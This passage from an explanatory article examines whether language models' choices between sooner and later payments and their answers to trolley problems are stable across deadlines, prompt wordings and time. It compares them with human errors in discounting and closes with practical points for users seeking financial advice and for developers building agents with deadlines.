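The method would extend easily to delays. Each step could offer $1,000 sooner than the last, from 60 months to 48 months and so on up to today, and each offer would be compared with the same fixed statements. A chooser who dislikes waiting should pick a sooner payment over those statements at least as often as a later one. Ross and colleagues used a similar test of competence.

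In the deadline experiment, Qwen3-4B's share of choices for the ten-year payment never fell as the horizon lengthened from six months to 50 years. The model therefore passes the test of monotonicity, although it usually chose that payment even when the deadline ruled it out. Claude Opus 4.7 met every deadline but fails the test because its share fell slightly at the longest horizons. A test of judgement under a stated horizon has to check where the answer switches as well as whether it moves in one direction.

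### When the test produces the instability

Some apparent instability comes from the experiment. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had found that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever kills one person and saves five. The original prompt named the problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?"

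GPT-4o said yes in 14 per cent of runs and no in 17 per cent. In the rest it refused or gave no clear answer. It said yes every time when the prompt described the scenario, and in 99 per cent of runs when asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Counting only the yes answers would have made a reluctance to answer look like a moral objection.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a full description also asked "Should I" and got no refusals. Perhaps the combination of a request for advice and a famous name caused them. The wordings are also not quite equivalent, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

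Part of the original difference remained. In the footbridge version, which involves pushing a person to their death to save the others, GPT-4o never said yes under any wording. With a full description, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 said yes in 71 and 43 per cent of runs. But GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, said yes in 92 per cent of runs when asked whether pushing was permissible. It also said yes to the trolley question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". This looks much more like a rule of thumb than a moral view.

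Some of the instability over time could have a similar origin, but refusals don't explain a preference for whichever option comes first, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed on questions with a correct answer. The objection is stronger for studies that offered only very generous premiums or required a perfectly smooth response. Effects of wording still matter to users, who write their own prompts and do ask "Should I".

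Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers changed over time even though the prompt and model version stayed the same. The model answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30.3 per cent of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14 per cent of 100 runs nine days later, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. OpenAI may have altered the safety filters or other software around the model. Time invariance can therefore fail even for a fixed version of a model.

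### People miscalculate too

It is tempting to compare the models with people who know what they want. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, give a reason to doubt that people's choices between delayed sums reveal this either. They asked participants to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and also immediate payments that came with a calculation, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 per cent each time. The second kind involves no waiting and has a correct answer:

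50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64

Participants valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. If the rounds had been months, they would have looked like hyperbolic discounters. With real delays, the implied annual rate of impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the calculations, which had no real delays, it fell by 4.8 points, 86 per cent as much. Enke and colleagues estimate from a separate comparison that valuation errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline in impatience over longer delays. When participants saw the same list of choices twice, they switched at a different point about 60 per cent of the time.

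So a model can discount hyperbolically, as GPT-4o appeared to, without sharing a human value. In people, most of the curve seems to come from difficulty with the arithmetic. Whether that is also true of models depends on how they answer. Fish and colleagues' competence test was close to one of these calculations, and models that could write out their reasoning made very few mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues accepted only "A" or "B", which leaves more room for arithmetic errors. Giving GPT-4o the shrinking payments in the same format would show whether its answers still follow a hyperbolic curve when the payments involve no delay.

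Complexity doesn't fully explain how people choose between payments. When Enke and colleagues delayed both payments by the same number of months, participants became somewhat more patient, while the equivalent change in the calculations had the opposite effect. Delaying both payments equally is therefore the better test for a real preference for the present, in models as well as in people.

If unstable answers alone ruled out having preferences, many people would have none, so the human comparison weakens that argument against the models. It gives little support to the claim that models have stable values. Enke and colleagues conclude that choices between sums of money are a poor measure of time preference.

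### Financial advice and agents with deadlines

People who ask a model whether to take money now or later usually don't give an interest rate or a date by which they need the money, so the model has to assume both. Stating them removes much of the guesswork. It also helps to ask again with the options in the opposite order. If the recommendation changes, as Claude Haiku 4.5's usually did, the model has no recommendation to give. A model's written reasoning is worth reading but doesn't guarantee a good answer, since reasoning in writing made Qwen3-4B turn down enormous premiums.

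The damage may be modest for stronger models. With no deadline stated, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reversed their choices only when the decision was close. Himmelreich worries that users will trust advice that depends on details they can't see, and a user who asks only once can't notice the problem. But these experiments used invented questions and did not follow people who acted on the advice, so they don't show how much anyone would lose.

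When an agent works on its own, its deadline gets closer as it works. A model that does well with the fixed deadlines in the investment prompts may not do well under these conditions. In Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 usually ran out of time, even with a countdown. Developers have good reason to let ordinary software track the time and stop the agent from starting a step it cannot finish before the deadline. It is unknown how much this would help outside a timed negotiation.

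Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models with unstable preferences may behave unpredictably when safety is at stake. Their evidence comes from a simple number game, which differs greatly from the work of an agent with real tools and an hour left. Developers would have to test such an agent on its own tasks and time limits, and repeat the tests even when the model's version number stays the same. OpenAI's interface returns a code that identifies the configuration behind each answer. Himmelreich did not save these codes but recommends that others do.
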